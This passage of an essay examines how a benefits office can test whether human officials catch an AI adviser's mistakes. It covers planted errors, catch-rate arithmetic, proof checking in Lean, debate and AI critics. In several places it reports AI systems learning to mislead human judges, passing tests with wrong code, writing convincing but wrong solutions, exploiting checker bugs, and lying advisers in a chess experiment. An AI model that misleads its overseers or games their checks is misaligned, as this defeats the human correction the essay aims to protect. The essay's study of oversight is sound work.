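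This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback on every trial makes the prevalence effect *larger*. The difference is probably in which trials get feedback. People who learn the right answer every time soon realise how rare the targets are. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people got feedback only after planted targets, which would have made targets seem more common. An office could give feedback only on planted mistakes anyway, because it doesn't have the right answers for its ordinary claims.

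Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues mention a concern that screeners who suspect a weapon, and then learn that it wasn't a fictional one, may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, an official who rejects a recommendation and gets no message about a planted error might conclude that the system was right. The office should explain that no message means only that no error was planted.

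Officials may resent the audit if they discover it by accident. The office can tell them that it plants errors, roughly how often and what it does with the scores, without revealing which claims are involved. Screeners know that airports monitor them in this way, and the scores still predict how they do in covert tests. According to research that Becker and colleagues cite, screeners found the work more engaging with planted images, and airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that didn't. (Those airports may have differed in other ways too.)

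Resentment is more likely if the scores affect people's pay. Bonuses or penalties would also give officials a reason to warn each other about planted errors or to reject any advice that looked slightly odd. Sharing results anonymously, as suggested in American Banker, avoids much of this. If the office wants to retrain individuals, it should wait until it has enough planted errors to judge them fairly.

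The audit could also damage officials' trust in the adviser. If the system is wrong on 2% of claims and the office plants errors in another 2%, officials might think the system is wrong twice as often as it is. They can correct for this if the office tells them which errors it planted. But they may not correct fully, so the office should occasionally ask them how often they think the system is wrong and compare their answers with its own best estimate.

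Officials may also learn to recognise the planted errors over time. The office can check for this by comparing catch rates on new planted errors with those on planted errors that have been in use for months. If officials catch far more of the old ones, they have probably learned to recognise them. The office can also show experienced officials a mixture of planted and natural errors and ask which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors have some telltale feature, which the office should find and remove.

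### Who writes the mistakes

Writing hundreds of realistic errors takes a long time, so an office might be tempted to have the AI adviser do it, but the adviser would then be writing the test used to judge whether humans can supervise it.

Suppose the system wrongly treats money that a claimant is holding for a relative as the claimant's own savings. When the office asks it for examples of bad advice, it may produce a recommendation that leaves this money out. That recommendation is correct, but the answer key marks it as an error. The audit would then take a point from an official who knows the rules and accepts the recommendation, and give one to an official who makes the same mistake as the system and rejects it.

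The system's supplier also has a conflict of interest. A high catch rate makes human supervision of the product look effective, so the supplier benefits when the planted errors are easy to catch. This could affect the choice of errors even if nobody intends to cheat, because the supplier's staff will think first of the mistakes they already know about.

An AI system from another developer would be a better source of mistakes, though it may have learned some of the same misconceptions from similar training data. Mistakes that claimants' representatives have proved on appeal are better still, because the representatives don't depend on the adviser and have good reason to find its faults. The office can use AI to turn these cases into new examples with different names and figures. It then needs at least one person who knows the rules well enough to spot wrong advice without asking the adviser,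 and who can check each answer against the law and the documents. The office should also keep the list of planted errors where the adviser can't read it.

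## Why the test fails when the adviser is more competent

An office's catch rate can fall each time it installs a better adviser, even if the audit is well run and the officials are as able and careful as before. When the adviser improves, an official who disagrees with it is less likely to be right, so a sensible official demands more evidence before rejecting its advice. The mistakes the adviser still makes may also be ones the official can't see. A supervisor therefore can't conclude from a lower catch rate alone that the officials have become lazy or lost their skills, though that may be so.

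### Who is right when the two disagree

Take an official who gets 80% of yes-or-no claims right when working alone, and an adviser that gets 98% right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the official does no worse than usual on the claims that the adviser gets wrong. The average result for 1,000 claims is then:

| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 784 | 196 |
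| Adviser wrong | 16 | 4 |

The official and the adviser disagree on 212 claims (21.2%), and the official is right on only 16 of those (7.5%). The official would be right in half of their disagreements if the adviser were right 80% of the time, and in 31% if the adviser were right 90% of the time.

An official who overrides the adviser at every disagreement is using only their own answers. They catch 16 of the 20 errors, a high catch rate of 80%, but also reject 196 correct recommendations and get only 800 claims right. An official who accepts every recommendation catches no errors but gets 980 claims right.

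The official's judgment still has value, because anyone who could pick out those 16 claims would get 996 right. The official could try to find them by overriding the adviser only when very sure, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that confidence is a less reliable guide than it seems.

Peng and colleagues proved a theorem about decision-makers whose confidence is *calibrated*. For example, when a calibrated official is 95% sure of an answer, that answer is right 95% of the time. Suppose a fixed rule turns the official's and the adviser's stated probabilities into a yes or a no, perhaps by averaging them or by following whichever of the two is more confident. Peng and colleagues showed that any such rule will do worse than *both* the official and the adviser in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same one.

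An official may be calibrated across all of their claims but not across the ones the adviser disputes. A perfectly calibrated official who is 95% sure of each of 1,000 answers is wrong on about 50. If the adviser disagrees on exactly those 50, the official is wrong in every disagreement.

The theorem allows an exception for a calibrated official who is completely certain, because such an official is never wrong and can safely override the adviser. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only "obvious" errors, such as a savings figure that the bank statement contradicts. The theorem also covers only what a rule can guarantee, so a rule that can fail in some situations may still work well in most. An office that records who turned out to be right in past disagreements has information that the theorem assumes is unavailable.

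Assuming independence was generous, since people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. If the official correctly judges 80% of all claims but only half of those the adviser gets wrong, the official is right in 5% of disagreements. The size of the adviser's lead matters more. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, where people and the model Sonnet were about equally accurate, only the person was right on 12.7% of questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%.

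### What happens when people advise themselves against a better adviser

If people override a better adviser too often, they should do worse with its advice than the adviser does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides data to check this by combining 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

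The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
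| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The third row fits the arithmetic. Always deferring to the better adviser would have given a score of zero, so the negative score suggests that the participants rejected good advice too often.

In one set of experiments, the researchers changed only the task and kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, then when only one of them was right, it would have been the person in 31% of the hotel cases and 61% of the bird cases.

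People can't have reached 90% on the birds just by sticking to their own answers, so they must have had some sense of when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on the AI. If so, a more competent adviser would be doubly hard to supervise, because the people it outperforms would have fewer correct objections and be worse at recognising them.

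The meta-analysis can't prove this. It measures overall performance, not catch rates, and the tasks on which the AI was better may differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone is also slightly unfair, since the winner may have been lucky. But that applies to both of the last two rows, and only one is negative.

An update from October 2026 found the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual ones. The researchers also did only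 small checks of the agents' work. Still, almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis, so the agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, argues that the pessimistic result may come from experiments that gave people little chance to learn. Feedback might well help, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the catch rate. The official in the example above would soon learn from feedback that the adviser is right in more than nine disagreements out of ten. If the official then deferred more often, accuracy would go up and the catch rate would go down.

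Less accurate people can also contribute when their answers are pooled with an AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models did better together than either did alone, because they made different errors. However, pooling doesn't require one person to decide which advice to reject.

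### Why a sensible official demands more evidence

So far, the official has overridden the adviser either at every disagreement or at none. A sensible official would reject a recommendation only when the evidence against it is strong enough. The strength required depends on the adviser's accuracy, *a*.

Before opening the file, the official should think that the odds of the advice being wrong are (1 − a) to a. The file then provides some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

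P(wrong | evidence) / P(right | evidence) = (1 − a)/a × P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | right).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how many times more likely the official would be to see this evidence if the advice were wrong than if it were right. When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the official should reject the advice if it is more likely wrong than right, which means that the odds are above 1. This happens when

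likelihood ratio > a/(1 − a).

If an adviser is right 80% of the time, an official should reject its recommendation only when a warning sign is more than 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, the sign has to be more than 0.98/0.02 = 49 times as common. Suppose the official notices an odd gap in the payslips that is ten times as common when the advice is wrong. The weaker adviser's recommendation is then about 71% likely to be wrong, so the official should reject it. The stronger adviser's recommendation is only 17% likely to be wrong, so the official should accept it.

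To see what this does to the catch rate, we can return to the two bell curves of signal detection theory. Let the official's suspicion x be centred on 0 for right advice and on d′ for wrong advice, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Dividing the height of the second curve by the height of the first gives a likelihood ratio of

exp(d′x − d′²/2).

Setting this equal to a/(1 − a) and solving for x gives the best threshold:

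x* = d′/2 + ln[a/(1 − a)]/d′.

The best catch rate is the share of the curve for wrong advice that lies above this threshold, which is

Φ(d′ − x*) = Φ(d′/2 − ln[a/(1 − a)]/d′),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The false rejection rate is Φ(−x*).

An official who is right on 80% of claims when working alone, and who overrides the adviser whenever they disagree, has a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 20%. Their discrimination is therefore d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, dividing ln 4 (1.386) by d′ gives 0.825, and the best catch rate is Φ(0.84 − 0.825), or about 51%. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, dividing ln 49 (3.892) by d′ gives 2.317, and the best catch rate is Φ(0.84 − 2.317), or about 7%.

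| Adviser's accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed | Best catch rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy if the official always defers | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 51% | 4.8% | 80% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 32% | 1.6% | 90% | 91.8% |
| 95% | 19 | 18% | 0.5% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 98% | 49 | 7% | 0.08% | 98% | 98.06% |

The official is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in every row. With the best adviser, though, 10,000 recommendations include only 200 errors. The official catches 14 of them and rejects 8 correct recommendations, for a net gain of six before subtracting the cost of checking. Few offices would pay someone to read 10,000 files for that gain.

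*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* re-analyzes earlier experiments and finds much the same contrast. In a hotel-review task where the AI was far better than people, even a perfectly rational decision-maker who saw both the person's answer and the AI's would have done only slightly better than by always following the AI. On law school admission questions, where the AI was about as accurate as people, the possible gain was much larger. Participants achieved only a small part of it, mainly because they accepted the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

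#### Stakes and mistaken beliefs

Wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it rarely do equal harm. Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* gives the general formula, which multiplies the required likelihood ratio by the harm of wrongly rejecting advice divided by the harm of wrongly accepting it. If wrongly accepting advice is ten times as harmful, the official with the 98% adviser needs a ratio of only 4.9, and the best catch rate is 46%. An official who then catches only 7% of the adviser's mistakes is making a serious mistake. But the problem returns when the adviser is more accurate. Once the adviser is right 99.8% of the time, the required ratio is back to about 50 and the best catch rate to 7%.

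People adjust their threshold to the advice they get, but they may not adjust it enough. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort simulated factory products into intact and defective ones by the length of a rectangle, with help from a red or green signal. Half of the students had a hard version of the task, in which their discrimination without the signal was about 1. When they used a signal with a discrimination of 2.3, they achieved only 2.0, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the signal. They changed their threshold when the signal changed, but only about half as much as they should have.

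A high threshold is also justified only if the accuracy figure behind it is right. Suppose an update lowers the adviser's accuracy from 98% to 80%, and the official, who hasn't heard, still demands a likelihood ratio of 49. The official will catch 7% of the errors and get about 81% of claims right, whereas an updated threshold would raise those figures to 51% and about 86%. The participants in the heart-sound experiment, who had heard that their system was 96% accurate, faced a similar problem. The official should also use a lower threshold for the kinds of claim the adviser gets wrong more often, such as the badly scanned ones.

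### When the visible errors disappear first

An official's catch rate could fall even if they used the same threshold for every adviser, because a better adviser may make different mistakes. Suppose an adviser makes 100 errors a month. The official catches 70 of them, such as wrong savings figures, and misses the other 30 because they depend on a misreading of the rules that the official shares. If an upgrade removes 65 of the errors the official would have caught and 10 of those they would have missed, the catch rate falls from 70% to 20%, or 5 of the remaining 25.

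| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the official can see | 70 | 5 |
| Errors the official can't see | 30 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 20 |

The official's ability hasn't changed, and a third fewer errors reach claimants, but the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 20%. If the upgrade had removed the same share of both kinds of error, the catch rate would have stayed at 70%.

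The visible errors will probably disappear first. Developers can most easily fix the mistakes that users report, and users report the ones they notice. Training that rewards a system for answers people approve of can have a similar effect, because people also approve of wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train chatbots on people's judgments. The researchers hired 35 people to judge a small language model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the judges caught 59% of the errors beforehand and 35% afterwards, although the model had hardly become more accurate.

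In a second task, student programmers judged code that the model had written, often by running a few simple tests. After training, the model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the tests. Wen and colleagues used small models and hurried judges, so the size of the effect may differ for today's systems. But nobody had set out to make the model misleading. The questions were also the same before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the result.

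Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect a similar problem when AI agents do research on the safety of other AI systems. They argue that this kind of training will leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect some errors to be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent testing whether a model is secretly scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues argue for these predictions but don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

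#### What a fixed set of planted errors can correct

The office can plant the same errors before and after the upgrade to find out whether the official or the adviser has changed. If the official catches 70 out of 100 both times, the drop from 70% to 20% in ordinary work must come from a change in the adviser's errors. Economists similarly track prices with a fixed basket of goods, so that a change in what people buy doesn't look like a change in prices.

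A basket of planted errors also goes out of date. After the upgrade, the official can see 70% of the planted errors but only 20% of the adviser's own. If an office used the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how many of the adviser's own errors its officials had missed, it would get about two, when the actual number was 20.

The office therefore needs the old set to track its officials and a new one, based on the adviser's current mistakes, to estimate how well those officials protect claimants. The new set is much harder to make because someone has to find errors that the officials can't see, and fewer people can do that as the adviser improves.

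### What a low catch rate can mean

A supervisor who sees a falling catch rate can use the fixed set, together with some correct recommendations, to narrow down the cause.

| Cause of the fall | Catch rate on the fixed set | Discrimination (d′) on the fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Officials have lost skill or check less | Falls | Falls |
| Officials demand more evidence | Falls | Stays the same |
| The adviser makes fewer visible errors | Stays the same | Stays the same |

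More than one of these can happen at once. The first two are hard to tell apart when the adviser is very good, because a sensible official hardly ever rejects correct advice. If officials reject 0.08% of correct recommendations, an office would need about 12,500 correct recommendations to see ten rejections. The office could instead ask officials to rate how doubtful each recommendation looks. An official who accepts nearly everything but rates the wrong recommendations as more doubtful than the right ones still has judgment.

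A good reason for a low catch rate doesn't make the official's signature more useful to a claimant. An official who has good reason to catch only 7% of 200 errors still approves the other 186.

Maximizing the catch rate would still be a mistake. Officials can raise it most easily by rejecting more advice. The official who overrode the 98% adviser at every disagreement raised it to 80%, but got 200 claims wrong instead of 20. The office could also go back to the old adviser, which in the upgrade example would raise the catch rate from 20% to 70% but let through 30 errors a month instead of 20.

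Real data show the same conflict. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided against the AI 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received its advice. The AI was right more often than not when it disagreed with someone, so the tie-breaking procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, even though it caught fewer of the AI's errors.

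## What a less competent person can still check

An official who couldn't have written a recommendation may still be able to check it without working out the answer again. They may be able to look up the document it cites, or notice that following it would achieve something nobody wanted. But when they disagree with the adviser about the answer itself, they should usually defer to the adviser if it gets more claims right than they do.

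### Answers that are easier to check than to find

To find the factors of 8,051 by hand, you have to try one prime number after another. If someone tells you that the factors are 83 and 97, you can confirm it with a single multiplication, whether or not you trust them. A claim that 8,053 is prime takes longer to check, because the obvious way is to try all 24 primes up to 89.

Even a very competent adviser is easy to check when it points to evidence, and much harder to check when it reports that there is nothing to find. For example, if an adviser on a benefit claim reports savings of £18,000 and links to the right line of the bank statement, an official of ordinary ability can check the figure in seconds. If it reports that the claimant has no undeclared income, the official has to read the whole file, and evidence of any such income may not be in it.

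Mathematics shows how far this kind of checking can go, because AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

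About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones by basic rules. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as taking expertise and persuasion out of the process. A person who couldn't follow one page of the proof can still run the check, and the result doesn't depend on what the AI system wrote about its own work.

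The kernel can also have bugs, and AI agents have become very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers added four more kernels after two rounds of such bugs in August 2026. A false proof would now have to get past several programs with different code. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent. The AI system Claude wrote both the program and that proof under a human expert's supervision, but the official kernel checked the proof.

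That expert was Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he mentions a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the checker to avoid writing a real proof, but he had not seen any agent do so unless asked. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the program, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

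for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, someone might restrict the statement to positive numbers but also add the condition that c is smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, the theorem is trivial, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A tester could plant conditions like this one to find out whether reviewers of formal statements actually read them.

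For many theorems, that reading is a big job. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result that originally took mathematicians tens of thousands of pages. To be sure what the formal statement means, a reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI system had proved it.

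Sometimes anyone who looks can see that a paper's Lean code doesn't match its claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

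Other mismatches are subtle. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the text of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version. According to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), they found an estimate that needs m + 4 derivatives in the text and m + 5 in the code. They also built a toy example in which an AI system corrected a false factorisation while translating it into Lean. Lean then approved the corrected version, so the check did not catch the mistake in the original.

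A benefits office could use a program to check that a recommendation follows from the savings rule and the figures in the file. But someone would first have to translate the rule into code, which includes deciding whether money that a claimant is holding for a relative counts as savings. If that decision is wrong, every refusal based on it will still pass the check. The official would not need to be better than the adviser at processing claims, but would need to understand what the rule is for.

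### Advisers who argue with each other

When nobody can formalise the question, a principal might learn more from two advisers who disagree than from one who sounds sure. Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023) describes a small experiment on the forum LessWrong that tried this with chess. A weak player faces a stronger opponent, with help from three advisers who are stronger still. Two of the advisers secretly want the player to lose. All three can explain their suggestions and criticise each other's, and the player chooses every move. The game is meant to model people asking AI systems for help making AI safe, when some of the systems might be deceiving them.

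Zane organised two games, both against a chess program and with three hours on the clock.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | Rated roughly 1500–1600 | Rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, where ratings tend to be higher |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's guess about the advisers | 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest one | Sure that one was lying, but hadn't realised there were two liars |

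The winner, Alex, tried to judge the moves and paid less attention to who was honest. Alex found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, and treated a unanimous recommendation as a strong signal. That was sensible, since a move all three advisers recommended must have had the honest adviser's support. (A principal with three AI advisers has no guarantee that any of them is reliable.)

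Even so, Alex misjudged some of the advice. The first serious mistake was a pawn move that one of the liars suggested and nobody strongly opposed. Later, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice to reach an endgame that looked easy to win, and Alex rejected it because it seemed like a trap. Knowing that some of the advice was bad made Alex more cautious about the good advice too.

The liars also did their job badly. One of them, Aphyer, gave almost entirely honest advice at first to gain trust, planning to betray Alex later, but the opponent collapsed before Aphyer had the chance. At one point Aphyer invented a danger to the queen to talk Alex out of what seemed the best move. Computer analysis later showed the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a possible disaster.

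In the second game, the player captured a rook on a liar's advice and lost soon afterwards. The honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a horrible blunder, but time was running out. The player was also unfamiliar with chess notation and had made at least one unintended move because of it.

Forum commenters disagreed about whether this confusion spoiled the experiment. One thought that a beginner who kept misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Another replied that people who depend on experts are usually confused and short of time, and that good advisers should anticipate this. Both could be right. To separate the harm done by lying from that done by confusion, the organiser would have needed the same kind of beginner to play with only honest advisers, and others to play with no advisers.

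Two games are too few to estimate how often a weak player would win, but the second illustrates a problem that a larger gap in skill is likely to cause. The advisers could hardly discuss specific sequences of moves with a beginner, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show that the others were wrong.

#### Debates with human judges

AI researchers have tested a similar idea called *debate*. Two advisers argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. Each side has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge may be able to settle the question by examining that step alone. Every such debate also contains a planted error, because one side has to defend a wrong answer.

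In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who had read a story debated the answer to a question about it in front of judges who hadn't read it. The judges were right 84% of the time. When they heard from only one reader, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time.

Much of this gain may come from just hearing both sides. If judges were equally ready to accept and reject the single expert's answer, an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a discrimination (d′) of about 1.3. Under signal detection theory, a judge with that d′ who can compare the case for the right answer with the case for the wrong one should choose correctly about 82% of the time. The rebuttals would then account for only a couple of percentage points.

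Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. The judges could easily check whether a debater's quotations appeared in the story.

These judges could have understood the text if they had been able to read it. But reading the text wouldn't help a principal whose adviser reasons better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. An official who has the whole file is closer to the second situation.

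*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests why debate might stop working as questions get harder. The debaters may come to rely on rules of thumb that they can't fully explain, which would give the side with the right answer a shrinking advantage. A judge's accuracy could then fall either because the arguments are harder to follow or because the debaters are winning with bad arguments. Researchers can't tell which from the number of right and wrong verdicts, so they need to know exactly where the flaws are.

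### AI critics

An official who has no rival adviser can use an AI critic, a system that looks for mistakes in the advice and describes them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) presented an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. To create training examples with known bugs, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each one as if they had found it while reviewing the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

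A critic's false objections matter a great deal when the adviser is usually right. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and a critic objects to 16 of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. An official who accepted every objection would catch 80% of the errors but also reject 98 correct recommendations.

An official who investigates each objection does much better. Checking all 114 at £30 each costs £3,420. In an earlier example, an official had to spend £30,000 checking all 1,000 recommendations to find 16 mistakes. Here the official may find the same number for about a ninth of the cost, if they can tell valid objections from mistaken ones. This is often easier than finding the mistake unaided, because the objection shows where to look.

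The critic's help makes it harder to tell whether the official caught the mistake. If the official opens the bank statement and sees £1,800 where the adviser reported £18,000, the official has evidence that came from neither system. That counts as independent judgment even though the critic pointed to the page. An official who rejects the advice just because the critic objected is like the recruitment manager who obeyed a second system's warnings. A tester can again plant false objections to see whether the official is checking the evidence or only following the critic.

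A tester can also ask what was wrong with the advice. Recchia and colleagues point out that studies have mostly examined whether judges reject flawed solutions, and far less often whether they find the real flaw. Their datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, coding, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts have judged the solutions in each dataset correct or flawed, and in most datasets they also recorded the error. The researchers can therefore score separately whether an AI model gives the right verdict and whether it identifies the right error.

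An especially useful part of their coding dataset consists of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. Someone who checks only the verdict will accept them all. A benefits office could write similar arguments. Suppose the adviser wrongly recommends refusal because it has misread the claimant's savings, and the critic objects that a payslip is missing. An official who rejects the recommendation because of the payslip has protected this claimant by luck, and may reject a correct refusal the next time a payslip is missing.

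Producing flawed solutions for these tests takes expertise. Recchia and colleagues had experts write some and review, and sometimes rewrite, others that AI models had produced. They also mention Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong but convincing solutions and a helpful one to write solutions that a weaker checker could verify. The sneaky model's solutions would provide planted errors that are harder to catch than those most people could invent. Training an adviser the way the helpful model was trained might make its advice easier to check.

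The main limit is that the critic misses some mistakes, including four of the 20 in the example above. If the official checks only what the critic flags, those four recommendations go through without any human judgment. A test containing only errors the critic can find would overstate the official's catch rate, so the tester should include some that the critic is known to miss. The critic also needs to improve as the adviser does, or the mistakes the critic misses will make up a growing share of those that remain.

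### Track records, agreement and interests

Sometimes the official can't judge the argument at all, with or without a critic. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses several kinds of evidence, including how well each expert answers the other's objections, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that someone is a practised debater. Such a reply is even weaker evidence when it comes from an AI adviser, because AI advisers nearly always reply that way.

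Track records are more promising. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Goldman points out that a claim only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can assess later. A benefits official can find out, for example, whether a tenancy the adviser called fake was genuine. This works well when outcomes arrive soon and don't depend on the decision, but an office that refuses a claim and never hears from the family again may never find out whether the adviser was right.

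Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If the followers would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, their agreement adds nothing. In general, when adviser B agrees with adviser A, the odds that A is right should be multiplied by

P(B agrees | A right) / P(B agrees | A wrong).

Suppose A and B answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. B then agrees with 90% of A's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so when they agree, the odds that A is right rise from 9:1 to 81:1, or from 90% to about 99%. If B still agrees with 90% of A's right answers but repeats 60% of its mistakes, agreement raises the chance that A is right only to about 93%. If B always copies A, the chance stays at 90%.

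An office can measure how often one AI system repeats another's mistakes by testing both on old claims with known answers. The official doesn't need to understand either system to use the result. But if two systems have similar training data, treating their answers as independent opinions will make an official too confident.

Goldman also tells novices to consider whether an expert has an interest in a particular answer. If a supplier earns more for each claim that an office closes without a second review, the office has a reason to distrust the supplier's system when it seldom recommends one. A catch test can't easily replace this evidence, because the supplier's interest could affect which claims the system treats as routine. Evidence about interests can also mislead, since a recommendation that profits the supplier may still be right.

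All these signs help an official decide how much to trust an adviser, or which of two advisers to trust, but they seldom show which one of 50 recommendations is wrong.

### When the advice mistakes what the principal wants

The principal should know more than even a very competent adviser about what the principal wants. A head of department may be unable to judge a forecast of overpayments, but can still object that it serves the wrong goal.

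Suppose an adviser compares two policies for claimants who don't answer a letter. Stopping their payments at once would save £5 million and wrongly cut off 2,000 people. Phoning them first would save £4 million and wrongly cut off 100. Before seeing any advice, the head of department has written down that avoiding one wrongful stop is worth £1,000. On that basis, phoning first is better:

| | Stop at once | Phone first |
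|---|---|---|
| Money saved | £5.0m | £4.0m |
| Cost of wrongful stops at £1,000 each | £2.0m | £0.1m |
| Net benefit | £3.0m | £3.9m |

A crude planted error would change the £1,000 to £100, which makes stopping at once look better by about £0.8 million. A subtler one would keep the £1,000 but count only the people wrongly cut off who appeal and win. If a tenth of them do, the effect on the result is the same. Every figure in the brief could be accurate, and the head would catch the error only by noticing that "successful appeals" is not what they meant by "people wrongly cut off". The mistake is like a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and spotting it takes no skill at forecasting.

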